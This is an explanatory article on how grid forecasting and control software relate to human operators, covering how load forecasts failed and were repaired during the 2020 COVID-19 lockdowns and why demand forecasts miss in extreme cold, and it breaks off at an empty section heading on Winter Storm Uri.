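# How Automated Grid Control and Load Forecasting Should Defer to Operators When Conditions Break from the Past

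## What do grid operators automate, and what is a regime break?

A power grid delivers electricity at the moment customers use it, and an organisation called the system operator keeps supply and demand equal across a region. Software predicts demand, works out which power plants to start, adjusts their output every few seconds and disconnects equipment that is in danger. Operators, the people on shift in the control room, supervise the software and have the authority to overrule it.

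All of this software relies on relationships that held in the past, such as how much demand rises on a hot afternoon, how fast the grid slows down after a plant fails, and what a working meter reads. A regime break is a change after which such relationships no longer hold. After a regime break, an automated system can continue unchanged, adapt, switch to a fallback (a simpler automatic behaviour that engineers fixed in advance), or defer to the operator by asking, warning or stopping. The best response depends largely on how much time there is and what the operator knows that isn't in the software's data.

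### Why supply must match demand

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators speed up as soon as supply exceeds demand and slow down as soon as it falls short. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, describes each of the continent's four large grids as a single machine whose generators all turn in step. The speed of that machine is the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz).

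The document compares balancing a power grid to running a water utility, where pumps fill a tank, customers draw from it, and someone has to keep the water level within very tight limits. Small mismatches between supply and demand are constant and harmless. But after the sudden loss of a large plant, frequency can drop far enough to cause cascading outages or a complete collapse unless something stops the fall.

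### One day in the control room

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its day begins with the load forecast, a prediction of demand for each hour. As PJM (2023) describes the process, the forecast covers the next seven days and software updates it once an hour. The inputs are past demand, the calendar and a weighted average of forecasts from three weather companies. Neural networks, which are programs that learn a relationship from many past examples, use these inputs to predict demand. Other programs search the record for similar days, and one tool gives the operator a shortlist to pick from. Operators also change the forecast by hand throughout the shift.

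The next step is unit commitment, which means deciding which plants to start. This has to happen early because some plants need many hours to warm up. *Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020) gives PJM's timetable at that date. PJM posted its forecast at 10:15 in the morning, and the day-ahead market closed at 11:00. That market uses the demand that buyers bid for, not PJM's forecast. PJM used its forecast in a further commitment calculation at 14:15, which it repeated at 18:00 if the inputs had changed. An optimisation program chooses the plants, and operators influence the choice mostly indirectly, by correcting the forecast. A bad forecast is hard to undo later because a slow plant that nobody started in the evening cannot supply power at seven the next morning.

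On the day itself, PJM's software makes a new forecast every five minutes for the next six hours by drawing a smooth curve from the latest measured demand into the hourly forecast. A dispatch program then uses the new forecast to find the cheapest combination of plant outputs that does not overload the lines. Both an operator's correction to the hourly forecast and any uncorrected error in it therefore affect the dispatch.

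Operators also depend on tools that monitor the network, which Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) listed in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a study for the US Department of Energy. A data system called SCADA reads the meters and controls equipment remotely. The state estimator calculates the condition of the whole grid from imperfect measurements, and contingency analysis works out what would happen if a given line or plant failed next. When these tools flag trouble, the operator decides whether to change the output of plants, switch lines to reroute power, or adjust demand, in the last resort by cutting customers off. Some limits call for immediate action, while operators have five minutes for a severe frequency deviation and thirty for certain voltage problems. A large disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, which the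 operator has to sort within those time limits.

Between dispatch runs, automatic generation control (AGC) trims the output of selected plants. It works from measurements that arrive every two to six seconds, and from them it calculates the area control error, or ACE. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

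B is the frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts (MW) per tenth of a hertz that represents the area's duty to help keep frequency steady. In NERC's example, an area has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310, with B at −50 and frequency at 60.01 Hz. The first bracket is −10 and the frequency term is −5. Subtracting the second from the first gives an ACE of −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. AGC sends such corrections to the plants without human approval, while the operator watches ACE and adds manual adjustments.

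Governors act faster still, within milliseconds to seconds. These devices on each generator raise output when frequency falls, much as cruise control does for a car on a hill. If frequency keeps dropping and reaches a set value, relays disconnect blocks of customers within fractions of a second. No operator takes part in either response, because people made the decision months or years earlier when they chose the settings.

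### Measuring a forecast's misses

Take a small region over four evening hours, with invented figures.

| Hour | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Residual (MW) | Miss as % of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | 9,800 | 10,000 | +200 | 2 |
| 17:00 | 11,110 | 11,000 | −110 | 1 |
| 18:00 | 12,000 | 12,500 | +500 | 4 |
| 19:00 | 12,240 | 12,000 | −240 | 2 |

The residual is actual demand minus forecast demand. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, is the average of the last column, ignoring the signs: (2 + 1 + 4 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.25%. Forecasters like it because they can use it to compare a small region with a large one. But it counts a forecast that was too high, which mostly wastes money, the same as one that was too low, which can leave the grid short of power. Averaging also hides the 18:00 miss, the only one in the table likely to worry an operator.

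A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value a stated share of the time. Suppose the forecaster predicts demand of 12,000 MW at 18:00, with a 90% interval from 11,600 to 12,400 MW, and actual demand falls outside it. One miss doesn't show that the interval is wrong, since a sound 90% interval misses about one hour in ten. If it missed half the hours in a week, the interval would be wrong.

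Reserve is generating capacity that the system operator holds back for forecast errors and sudden failures. If the region has 1,200 MW of reserve, the 18:00 forecast error uses 500 MW and leaves 700 MW. If an 800 MW plant then fails, the region is 100 MW short, although the reserve could have covered either event alone.

### A break or a bad day

Large forecast errors happen in ordinary conditions. On hot days, PJM's demand changes by about 2,600 MW for each degree Fahrenheit, compared with as little as about 400 MW at other temperatures. If the weather companies forecast a hot afternoon three degrees too low, the load forecast will be roughly 7,800 MW too low, even though the load model worked correctly. The model doesn't need to be fixed before the next day's forecast, because the error came from the temperature input and the relationship between heat and demand hasn't changed.

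In the spring of 2020, by contrast, pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4% between March and May, according to *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024). A perfect weather forecast would not have helped, because people were using electricity differently at the same temperature. Operators can distinguish the two cases afterward with a "backcast", which Anastasio lists among PJM's daily routines, by rerunning the load models with the weather that was actually measured. An error that disappears in the backcast came from the weather forecast, while one that persists with the same sign day after day points to a break. A single bad backcast could still be due to a holiday or a storm.

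Breaks come in four kinds, and they call for different remedies.

Demand behaviour can change suddenly, as it did in the lockdowns, or so slowly that the break has no date. Rooftop solar panels have been lowering midday demand on PJM's grid for years, and data centres are now changing demand again. Walter and colleagues write that gradual decline makes it hard to tell when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

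Inputs can leave the range of past data, usually during record cold. Customers may be responding normally to the temperature, but the model has no examples of it and must extrapolate from milder days. PJM's own figures suggest this is risky, because the effect of one degree on demand varies more than sixfold across temperatures the region sees every year. There is little reason to expect that effect to stay constant outside that range.

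Measurements or tools can fail while demand and the grid remain normal. A frozen meter or a stalled state estimator gives both operators and software a false picture, and Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that errors in the grid model can produce false alarms or, worse, no alarm when action is needed. At ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, most anomalies in real-time prices came from faulty input data for the dispatch program, and some could go undetected for more than six months, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

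Finally, the grid itself can respond differently to the same event. Heavy spinning generators slow a fall in frequency. Solar farms and batteries, which connect through power electronics, do so only to the extent that their controls imitate this effect. With fewer spinning machines running, losing the same plant makes frequency fall faster and leaves less time for other equipment to respond. The bias setting B builds a similar assumption into AGC. Suppose an area sends out an extra 50 MW when frequency drops by 0.1 Hz. With B at −50, ACE stays at zero and AGC does not adjust the plants' output. If engineers set B at −30 years ago, when the area's response was weaker, ACE becomes +20 MW and AGC starts cutting output while frequency is still low. NERC notes that early research found it better to set B too large in magnitude, which errs towards extra output, than too small.

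Different kinds of break can overlap, as when a winter storm pushes temperatures out of range and disables meters on the same night. An operator who sees a run of large residuals often won't know which kind of break caused them, or whether there was one.

### Degrees of deference

The mildest response an automated system can make is to keep forecasting but widen its prediction interval, so that the operator can hold more reserve. The Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, a consultancy's account of its own work for Great Britain's system operator, describes a similar model. The model recommends an amount of reserve for a level of risk that experts can adjust, and it shows engineers what is driving the figure. This approach only works if the interval widens when conditions become unusual, but an interval fitted to ordinary days may stay narrow.

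A warning goes further, because it alerts the operator that the output may be unreliable. Warnings are easy to produce, but they do little good if operators don't know how to respond. PJM once tried software that flagged unusual demand at individual points on the grid, and staff could watch the anomalies appear as a storm crossed an area. Walter and colleagues report that the display gave staff no guidance on what to do about the anomalies, and PJM dropped the project.

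Requiring a person's approval before an automated system acts protects the grid only as far as that person can check what they are approving. In December 2023 National Grid ESO (2023), as Great Britain's system operator was then called, introduced a tool that lets engineers choose from an optimised list of small plants and batteries and send hundreds of instructions at the press of one button. Engineers do not have time to examine each instruction, so they approve the batch by judging whether the list as a whole looks sensible.

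In the most extreme case, the software stops and hands the task to the operator. A past version of the North American rule on AGC, NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0b*, required the organisation responsible for balancing to adjust generation manually if AGC became inoperative. Cassiadoro and colleagues likewise make the ability to take manual control a condition for operators to accept any new tool. A handover is the most demanding case for the operator, who may have supervised the automation for so long that they no longer know the situation well enough to take over.

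The time available at each step of the control-room day limits which of these degrees are possible. A day-ahead forecast leaves operators hours, which is enough for any of them. Dispatch leaves minutes, which is enough to approve a plan but seldom to rework it. AGC completes a cycle in seconds, so it can warn operators or stop, but waiting for their decision is not practical. Governors and relays act before an operator can respond, so any caution has to be built into their settings beforehand.

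### AI in forecasting and control rooms by 2026

In 2021 Cassiadoro and colleagues knew of very little machine-learning research that had been validated and used on a live grid. Interest in the technology was already wide. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, drew on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. Its working group chose five applications for their maturity and the sector's interest in them: forecasting renewable output, assessing stability, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images and relieving congested lines. Most of these applications provide information for a person to review.

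System operators' own documents from 2025 and 2026 show much the same division. ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, from two hours to a week ahead, and was developing a tool to trace price anomalies. It listed advising operators during emergencies only as a possible future use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. ERCOT blamed slow adoption partly on the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

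PJM has used neural networks for its load forecast for years, but it keeps operators in charge of control. It had built its tools to handle single failures. After a 2022 storm with 16 transmission outages, its researchers tested a method for deciding which customers to disconnect when several lines are in trouble at once. The tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues write that PJM concluded after an internal discussion that an operator would have to verify each plan before it went out. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever". The AI tool that Khan's article presents as already in use, HyperQ, reviews applications from new power plants and has no part in running the grid.

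In these documents, Great Britain has gone furthest towards automatic action, though largely without machine learning. The National Energy System Operator (NESO, 2025) reported in June of that year that its new platform could create and send dispatch instructions automatically, and that 36% more small plants and batteries had received instructions since October. NESO's *Balancing programme* describes the bulk dispatch of wind farms as rule-based. A separate NESO programme, Volta, aims to use machine learning for forecasting and dispatch decisions. According to NESO's outline, Volta is also meant to give operators tools for comparing scenarios.

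AI for the control room is nonetheless attracting money and interest. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that wider use was being held back by outputs that were uneven or that nobody could audit. One expert said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done or why. Operators seem torn. Fifteen in the Nordic countries said in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) that automation was essential, but that they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills it would demand.

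Advice and action are less separate than these documents suggest. A load forecast counts as advice because an operator can change it. But if nobody does, it feeds into unit commitment and the five-minute dispatch, and plants start, stop and change output because of it. Machine learning has been acting on the grid in this way for years, and the safeguard is for the operator to notice in time that the forecast is wrong.

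## How did load forecasts fail in the 2020 lockdowns, and what repaired them?

When France went into lockdown in March 2020, shops and offices closed, electricity demand fell, and weekday demand began to resemble Saturday demand. EDF, the country's main electricity provider, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects of the calendar, the weather and recent demand. The model's mean absolute percentage error is usually around 1%, but in the first weeks of lockdown it was around 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), the EDF researchers Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude tested ways to repair the model with less manual work.

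### The French model

A GAM treats demand as a sum:

demand = constant + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + random error

Each f is a curve fitted to past data, with a penalty on sharp bends so that it doesn't follow every unusual day. The French model uses the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature and its running averages, a slow trend, and demand one day and one week earlier. The researchers fitted 48 of these models, one for each half-hour of the day, to data from January 2012 to August 2019.

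The model used the previous day's demand as an input, so its forecasts reflected the drop a day late. But it had also learned how demand usually changes from one day of the week to the next. Demand is normally much higher on Monday than on Sunday, and the model kept predicting that jump while offices were shut, so its forecasts stayed too high. Adding ARIMA, a standard add-on that extrapolates a model's recent errors, only reduced the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for the first month from 4.83% to 4.28%.

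### Updating with a Kalman filter

Fitting a new model needs years of data, and the researchers had days. They therefore froze the curves and attached a multiplier to each one, which left about ten numbers to learn. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, updates these multipliers after each new observation. It assumes that

demand = θ · f + noise with variance σ²

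next θ = θ + a random step with covariance Q

where f is the list of frozen effects for that day and θ is the list of multipliers. The filter also keeps a matrix P, which measures how uncertain the multipliers are. Once actual demand is known, it calculates

gain K = P f ÷ (fᵀ P f + σ²)

new θ = θ + K × (actual demand − θ · f)

new P = P − K fᵀ P + Q

The bracketed term in the second line is the residual, and the gain sets how much of it counts as a lasting change. If Q is small, P stays small, which keeps the gain small, so most of even a large residual counts as noise.

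An example with one multiplier and invented numbers shows the effect. Let f be 1, so that θ is the level of demand in gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). Demand and the filter's estimate of it both start at 60, with σ² = 0.9, P = 0.1 and Q = 0.01. The gain is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1. If demand drops to 54 and stays there, the estimate falls to 59.4 after one day and 58.9 after two. Suppose instead that an analyst knows a lockdown starts that morning and raises Q for that one date, so that P becomes 3.6. The gain rises to 3.6 ÷ 4.5 = 0.8, and the estimate falls to 55.2 after one day and 54.7 after two. As more data arrive, P shrinks and the gain falls back toward 0.1.

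Obst and colleagues tried two versions of the filter. The static filter sets Q to zero, which assumes the multipliers never change, and the dynamic filter uses the Q that best fits the pre-lockdown data. In the first month of lockdown, the static filter's MAPE was 4.81%, barely below the untouched GAM's 4.83%, and the dynamic filter's was 3.66%. When the researchers entered the break date in each filter, as in the example, the static filter's error fell to 2.79% and the dynamic filter's to 2.73%.

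Entering the date also changes the prediction interval, because the filter computes its forecast variance as fᵀ P f + σ². In the example, this variance rises from 1.0 to 4.5, which widens a 90% interval from about ±1.6 GW to ±3.5 GW on the first morning, before any bad forecast has come in. The width is only approximate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) applied such filters to the regions of Great Britain and found that their intervals did not always contain the stated share of outcomes, so it added a second adaptive step to correct them.

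### Fine-tuning, and a week's notice from Italy

Fine-tuning changes the shape of each curve, which the filter can only stretch or shrink as a whole. It starts from the old coefficients and takes 50 to 100 small steps, each in the direction that reduces the squared error on the new data. Because it stops after so few steps, the coefficients stay near their old values unless changing them greatly reduces that error.

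In France, fine-tuning changed almost only the coefficients on earlier demand. It lowered the weight on the previous day's demand for working days, most of all for Monday, and raised it for the weekend, most of all for Saturday, because Fridays were no longer busy. This corrected the old model's weekly pattern. The fine-tuned model's MAPE in the first month was 2.78%, nearly the same as that of the filter with the break date.

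Neither method can do much on the first morning of a lockdown, when there are no lockdown data to learn from. But Italy had locked down on 9 March, about a week before France. Obst and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model on Italian data up to 15 March and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian annual consumption and added them to the French coefficients.

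Over the first two days, the forecast with the Italian changes had a root mean square error (an average that gives extra weight to large misses) of 1,984 MW, against 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with the break date and 3,005 MW for the ordinary GAM. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and in the second period the forecast with the Italian changes had almost twice the error of the ordinary GAM. Further fine-tuning on French data as they came in removed the problem.

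### Mixing the forecasts

The researchers had a dozen forecasts and could not know which would be best the next day, so they combined them in a weighted average. An algorithm called ML-Poly resets the weights after each observation and gives more weight to forecasts that would have improved the average so far. One of the twelve was a deliberately crude forecast that ran the ordinary GAM as if every day were a Saturday.

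| MAPE (%) | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 Mar 2020 | 16 Mar – 15 Apr 2020 | 16 Apr – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Static filter | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Static filter, break date entered | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Dynamic filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Dynamic filter, break date entered | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned GAM | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| GAM with Italian changes | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
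| The same, then fine-tuned | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| Every day is Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Mixture without Saturday | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Mixture with Saturday | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The Saturday forecast had the largest error in the first month, 6.09%, yet adding it to the mixture cut the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, the best result in that column. The other forecasts tended to be too high, so averaging them could not cancel their errors. The Saturday forecast was too low, so it offset them. For example, if demand is 50 GW and the two forecasts are 52 GW and 46 GW, a mixture with two thirds of the weight on the first is exactly right. After mid-April, when the adaptive models had caught up, the Saturday forecast made the mixture very slightly worse.

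People supplied the two things that helped most in that first month, the date when demand broke from its past pattern and the idea that a lockdown weekday is like a Saturday. Both came from knowing why demand had dropped, which wasn't in the model's data. The software then calculated, for each half-hour, how far to move the multipliers and how much weight to give the Saturday forecast, which nobody could have done as well by hand.

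These errors are probably smaller than a control room would have seen, because the researchers used observed temperatures, while a real day-ahead forecast has to rely on predicted ones. All the methods had this advantage, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them. A more serious problem is that Obst and colleagues chose the break date in hindsight. They picked 16 March, although the lockdown officially began at midday on the 17th, because people's behaviour had already changed. A forecaster who followed the government's order would have been a day late, and many breaks come without an order, so software would have to find the date itself. The comparison also leaves out the forecasts that EDF's experts had corrected by hand, so it shows that adaptive models beat an uncorrected model, but not whether they beat the experts.

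### Why PJM's errors cost little

At PJM, where the lockdowns cut demand by about a tenth, the mean error of the day-ahead forecast rose to about 3% between 1 March and 7 April 2020. By percentage error, March 2020 was the fourth-worst month since January 2014, and the first week of April was worse. But by total megawatts of error, March was the 23rd-worst of 76 months.

The two rankings differ because demand is low in spring. According to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*, demand peaked at under 87,000 MW on 19 March, compared with over 151,000 MW the previous July. A 3% error is about 2,600 MW at the March peak and 4,500 MW at the July peak. PJM also has more spare capacity in mild weather, since it needs far fewer of the plants that serve its summer peak. The lockdown forecasts were mostly too high, which is less dangerous than too low, so the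 lockdowns put little strain on reliability even though they made demand hard to forecast.

Low demand raised some costs even where the forecast was right. Graf, Quaglia and Wolak (2020) found in *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* that Italy's day-ahead wholesale prices fell by 45%, but the cost of changing plant schedules afterwards to keep the grid secure rose by 73%. They attribute much of the rise to plant owners who could charge more because the operator had few alternatives, but say extra security limits may explain part of it.

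PJM's staff had to decide whether its forecasting software should learn from the lockdown. According to a report listed under RTO Insider's *COVID-19* coverage, PJM was trying to keep its near-term algorithm from using pandemic data. E&E News' *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'* describes the opposite approach, in which the forecast learns from each day's lower demand and drops again the next day. Learning from the lockdown reduces the next day's error, but it may make the model less accurate once offices reopen. Excluding the lockdown data avoids that problem, but operators must correct the forecast in the meantime. PJM's dispatchers did so, and by PJM's account their changes made the forecast much more accurate.

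### Corrections by hand

In ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the manager of its forecasters described a simple procedure. The forecasters first predicted demand as if there were no pandemic, then adjusted for the gap between such predictions and actual demand over the previous days and weeks. Demand was 3% to 5% below normal. Its daily shape reminded them of snow days, when schools close, with a slow rise in the morning and more use in the afternoon. Snow days gave them a past pattern similar to lockdown demand, as Saturdays had for EDF's researchers.

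In New York, the worst of the error passed fairly quickly. The root mean square error of the state's day-ahead forecast was 326 MW in the week schools closed, 695 MW in the first full week of lockdown and about 580 MW two weeks later. Even the highest of these was close to the forecast's ordinary error of 666 MW, measured over a random sample of hours from earlier years that included hot summers. In New York City, however, the error was still rising in the second week. By June, Alonge and Edelson (2020), in *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, were comparing the operator's main model with a separate model for the pandemic.

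Spain's forecast for 1 May 2020 was much too low, which is the more dangerous direction for an error. Its model has a separate effect for each holiday, and 1 May normally cuts demand by 25%. In 2020 the holiday cut it by only 15%, since many of the people who would have had the day off were already at home. The model subtracted the usual holiday effect from a level that the lockdown had already lowered, so it counted part of the same drop twice. In *Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, which the Spanish system operator funded, Caro and Juan (2022) responded by scaling down the holiday effects, and expected to keep doing so in 2021 because of teleworking. Someone who had just lowered the whole forecast by hand could easily have made the same mistake as the model.

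Human estimates could also miss badly. India's prime minister asked the country to switch off its lights for nine minutes at 9 pm on 5 April 2020. POSOCO, the national grid operator, had two days' notice of the event and its exact time. It based its estimate on demand before and after households turned on their lights the previous Sunday evening, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. A summary of POSOCO's *Preliminary Report on Pan India Lights Switch Off Event* gives the expected drop as 12,000 to 14,000 MW, assuming that people would switch off only their lights. Prayas' *Insights from eMARC on response to lights off event* reports an actual drop of about 31,000 MW. Social media posts had advised people to switch off every appliance, which may explain part of the difference.

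The grid operated without a major incident. POSOCO had sent control centres around the country detailed instructions on generation, frequency and voltage. It was also lucky that demand changed more slowly than it had expected. It had planned for a change lasting two to four minutes, but demand began falling at 8:45 and recovered by 10:10.

### Did mobile phone data help?

In California, the system operator's average over-forecast grew from 1.28% in April 2019 to 5.39% in April 2020, even after a month of manual adjustments. Models with no input showing that people were at home might do better with data on their movements. In 2020 Google and Apple published daily indexes of movement, built from phone locations and requests for directions. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used these indexes as inputs to a neural network.

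Mobility data covered only a few months, too little to train a network well. Chen and colleagues therefore trained networks for several regions together. The regions share the first layers, which learn how movement and weather generally relate to demand, and each region has its own final layers. They expected regions at different stages of lockdown to supply the variety that one region's short history lacked. The table gives the MAPE for five of their twelve regions in the first half of May 2020.

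| MAPE (%) | Seattle | Boston | New York state | California | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2018–2019 only | 15.01 | 6.55 | 12.91 | 8.51 | 22.71 |
| Retrained on February–April 2020 | 7.55 | 15.26 | 15.55 | 7.77 | 8.31 |
| Retrained with mobility data | 6.51 | 4.38 | 6.25 | 5.97 | 5.93 |
| With mobility data and shared layers | 2.28 | 2.91 | 5.24 | 3.15 | 4.1 |

Retraining on recent data halved the forecast error in Seattle but more than doubled it in Boston. The networks trained on a single region, with or without mobility data, were also much less accurate in the second test week than in the first, a sign that they had overfitted to a few weeks of spring data.

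The gains from mobility data look large partly because the neural network's error was so high without it. EDF's GAM, left unadjusted, had an error of 3.12% in France between mid-April and early June, lower than the 4.1% of Chen and colleagues' best network. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the network had to use weather forecasts and the periods differ. Still, the gap between the network's starting error of 22.71% and the GAM's 3.12% reflects differences between the models more than the weather. The network, trained on normal years, seems to have lost much more accuracy during the lockdowns.

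*Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (Wang and Wang, 2021) compared three kinds of neural network over the ten weeks after New York State's stay-at-home order. Training the networks only on weekends from before the lockdown helped most. It cut the main network's error from 5.32% to 3.85%, compared with 3.22% in normal times. This is another use of the Saturday idea, and it works from the first day of a lockdown with data that every system operator has.

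Mobility data could not help in the first week, because the networks had no examples of lockdown movement to learn from. Wang and Wang call the improvement after that slight, but even this is generous, because they compare all three networks with the main one's earlier error of 5.32%. The main network's error fell to 5.21%, while the other two networks' errors rose from their own earlier levels, from 4.48% to 4.84% and from 4.85% to 5.26%. Adding counts of COVID-19 cases did more harm, with errors between 5.38% and 8.05%.

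Other tests of mobility data had better results. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) used the data only to correct an existing model's residuals, with a simple linear formula that needs very few observations. It reports errors 25% to 40% smaller. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) found a gain of roughly 10% across the main types of model during the 2022–23 energy crisis, when French demand changed again.

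Mobility data seem to help less when the model already follows recent demand well. In *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), a thesis that covers the French energy crisis, these data cut the static Kalman filter's error from 2.20% to 1.63% with holidays left out, but the dynamic filter's only from 1.58% to 1.39%. In the British work on adaptive forecasts, removing two inputs that are hard to obtain likewise hurt the adaptive model less than the fixed one. Demand shows within days that people have stayed at home. Phone data might show it sooner, but *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) points out that they are patchy and hard to obtain.

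### After the first lockdown

The French approach was tested publicly in early 2021, in a competition to forecast electricity demand after the arrival of COVID-19. From 18 January to 16 February, entrants predicted the next day's hourly demand for an undisclosed place where demand averaged 1,100 MW. Two of the EDF researchers won, and *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes their method.

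By January 2021, ten months after the break, specifying a break date no longer reliably improved forecasts. A GAM unchanged since before the pandemic had an average error of 22.7 MW. The static filter reduced this to 17.0 MW, but with a break date of 1 March 2020 its error was 28.4 MW, worse than no adaptation. After the break date, this filter again assumes that nothing changes, so in January it was probably still averaging over the spring lockdown. The dynamic filter keeps adapting, and the break date reduced its error from 15.3 to 14.3 MW. A filter with a larger Q, set from the 2020 data, did better than either, with an error of 12.4 MW.

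De Vilmarest and Goude also tested VIKING, which continually estimates Q and σ² from the data. When residuals grow, it can raise its gain without anyone entering a date. In the version they completed after the competition, its error with the GAM was 12.7 MW, close to that of the best setting chosen by hand. A mixture of 28 forecasts had an error of 10.9 MW, or about 1% of average demand.

Later work has made these methods easier to run. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) reuses a small set of filtered GAMs for many local forecasts, and this worked well during the first French lockdown without expert intervention. Computing time is hardly an obstacle. In *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025), adapting a model with the static filter took 1.7 seconds, and VIKING took 215 seconds on top of the time for the dynamic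 filter. Information from people still has some value. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) tested forecasts of up to a year ahead in 24 European countries in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, and found that adding information about the lockdowns improved accuracy during the pandemic.

De Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their method during the 30 days of the competition, and the changes made their forecasts slightly worse overall. On 8 February they replaced the mixture with a single model that had been by far the best over the previous week, then went back to the mixture the next day. On other days they blended in a second mixture, removed it because it was making the forecasts worse, and later brought it back for a Sunday. Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their first strategy. They concluded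 that they should have trusted the mixture. Most of their changes were reactions to recent errors that the mixing algorithm was already using, whereas in the French lockdown the researchers had given the software information it did not have.

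## How do forecasts fail in extreme cold and heat?

In extreme cold or heat, the temperature can move outside the range of a forecasting model's training data overnight. During the lockdowns, people changed how they used electricity at ordinary temperatures, and EDF's adaptive filters had weeks to adjust. A winter storm can push demand to a record and pass within three days, so a model that learns from the previous day's forecast error may still be adjusting when the weather turns mild.

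The same cold freezes power plants and gas wells, so the accuracy of a demand forecast doesn't by itself determine whether a system operator runs short of power. Official inquiries into two American storms, Uri in February 2021 and Elliott in December 2022, let us roughly separate forecast errors from plant losses. Forecast errors were a minor problem in Uri and a serious one in Elliott, but the loss of power plants was a larger problem in both storms.

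### Why demand outruns the model

Electric heating causes much of the trouble with forecasts in cold weather. A heat pump moves heat into a house from the air outside, which takes less electricity than making the heat. On very cold days it can't move enough, so a resistance heater, which makes heat directly from electricity, supplies the rest. Electricity use per home can be up to four times as high at −10°F as at 32°F, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by NERC and FERC, the federal agency that regulates interstate power and gas.

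In a made-up example, a house needs 0.2 kW of heat for each degree below 65°F. Its heat pump can deliver up to 7 kW of heat, using half a kilowatt of electricity for each kilowatt. The house draws 2.5 kW at 40°F and 3.5 kW at 30°F, so each degree colder adds 0.1 kW. Below 30°F the pump is at its limit, and a resistance heater supplies the remaining heat. It uses a full kilowatt of electricity for each kilowatt of heat, so each further degree adds 0.2 kW. At 10°F the house draws 7.5 kW, but a straight line through the milder days predicts 5.5 kW. Across a million such houses, the forecast would be 2,000 MW too low. An error in the temperature forecast also causes twice as large an error in the demand forecast below 30°F as above it.

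The speed of a temperature change also matters. Heaters normally switch on and off, so only some of them are running at any moment. After a drop like the one in Chattanooga, Tennessee, on 23 December 2022, when the temperature fell from 49°F to 7°F, heaters have to run constantly to keep houses at the same temperature. Air conditioners can behave similarly in a heat wave. Once nearly all of them are running constantly, each additional degree adds less demand than before, so a model that extrapolates from ordinary summer days could forecast too much demand.

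More data would help, but very cold days are rare. Most of the system operators in the Elliott inquiry used three years of past demand in their models. One faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows and had no demand data for such cold. Elliott also struck at the start of the Christmas weekend, when most operators expected demand to fall as it usually does, but the cold kept it up. Spain's forecast for 1 May 2020 had gone wrong in the same way.

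Using older data creates another problem, because homes were heated differently ten years ago. POWER Magazine reports that electric heating should contribute 5,533 MW to New England's winter peak by 2035–36. In the Northwest, the projected winter peak for 2025–26 was 9.3% above the previous year's, partly because of electric heating, data centres and chip factories. Demand data from an old cold snap may therefore be a poor guide to current demand, even if no other data is available at that temperature.

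### Uri, February 2021

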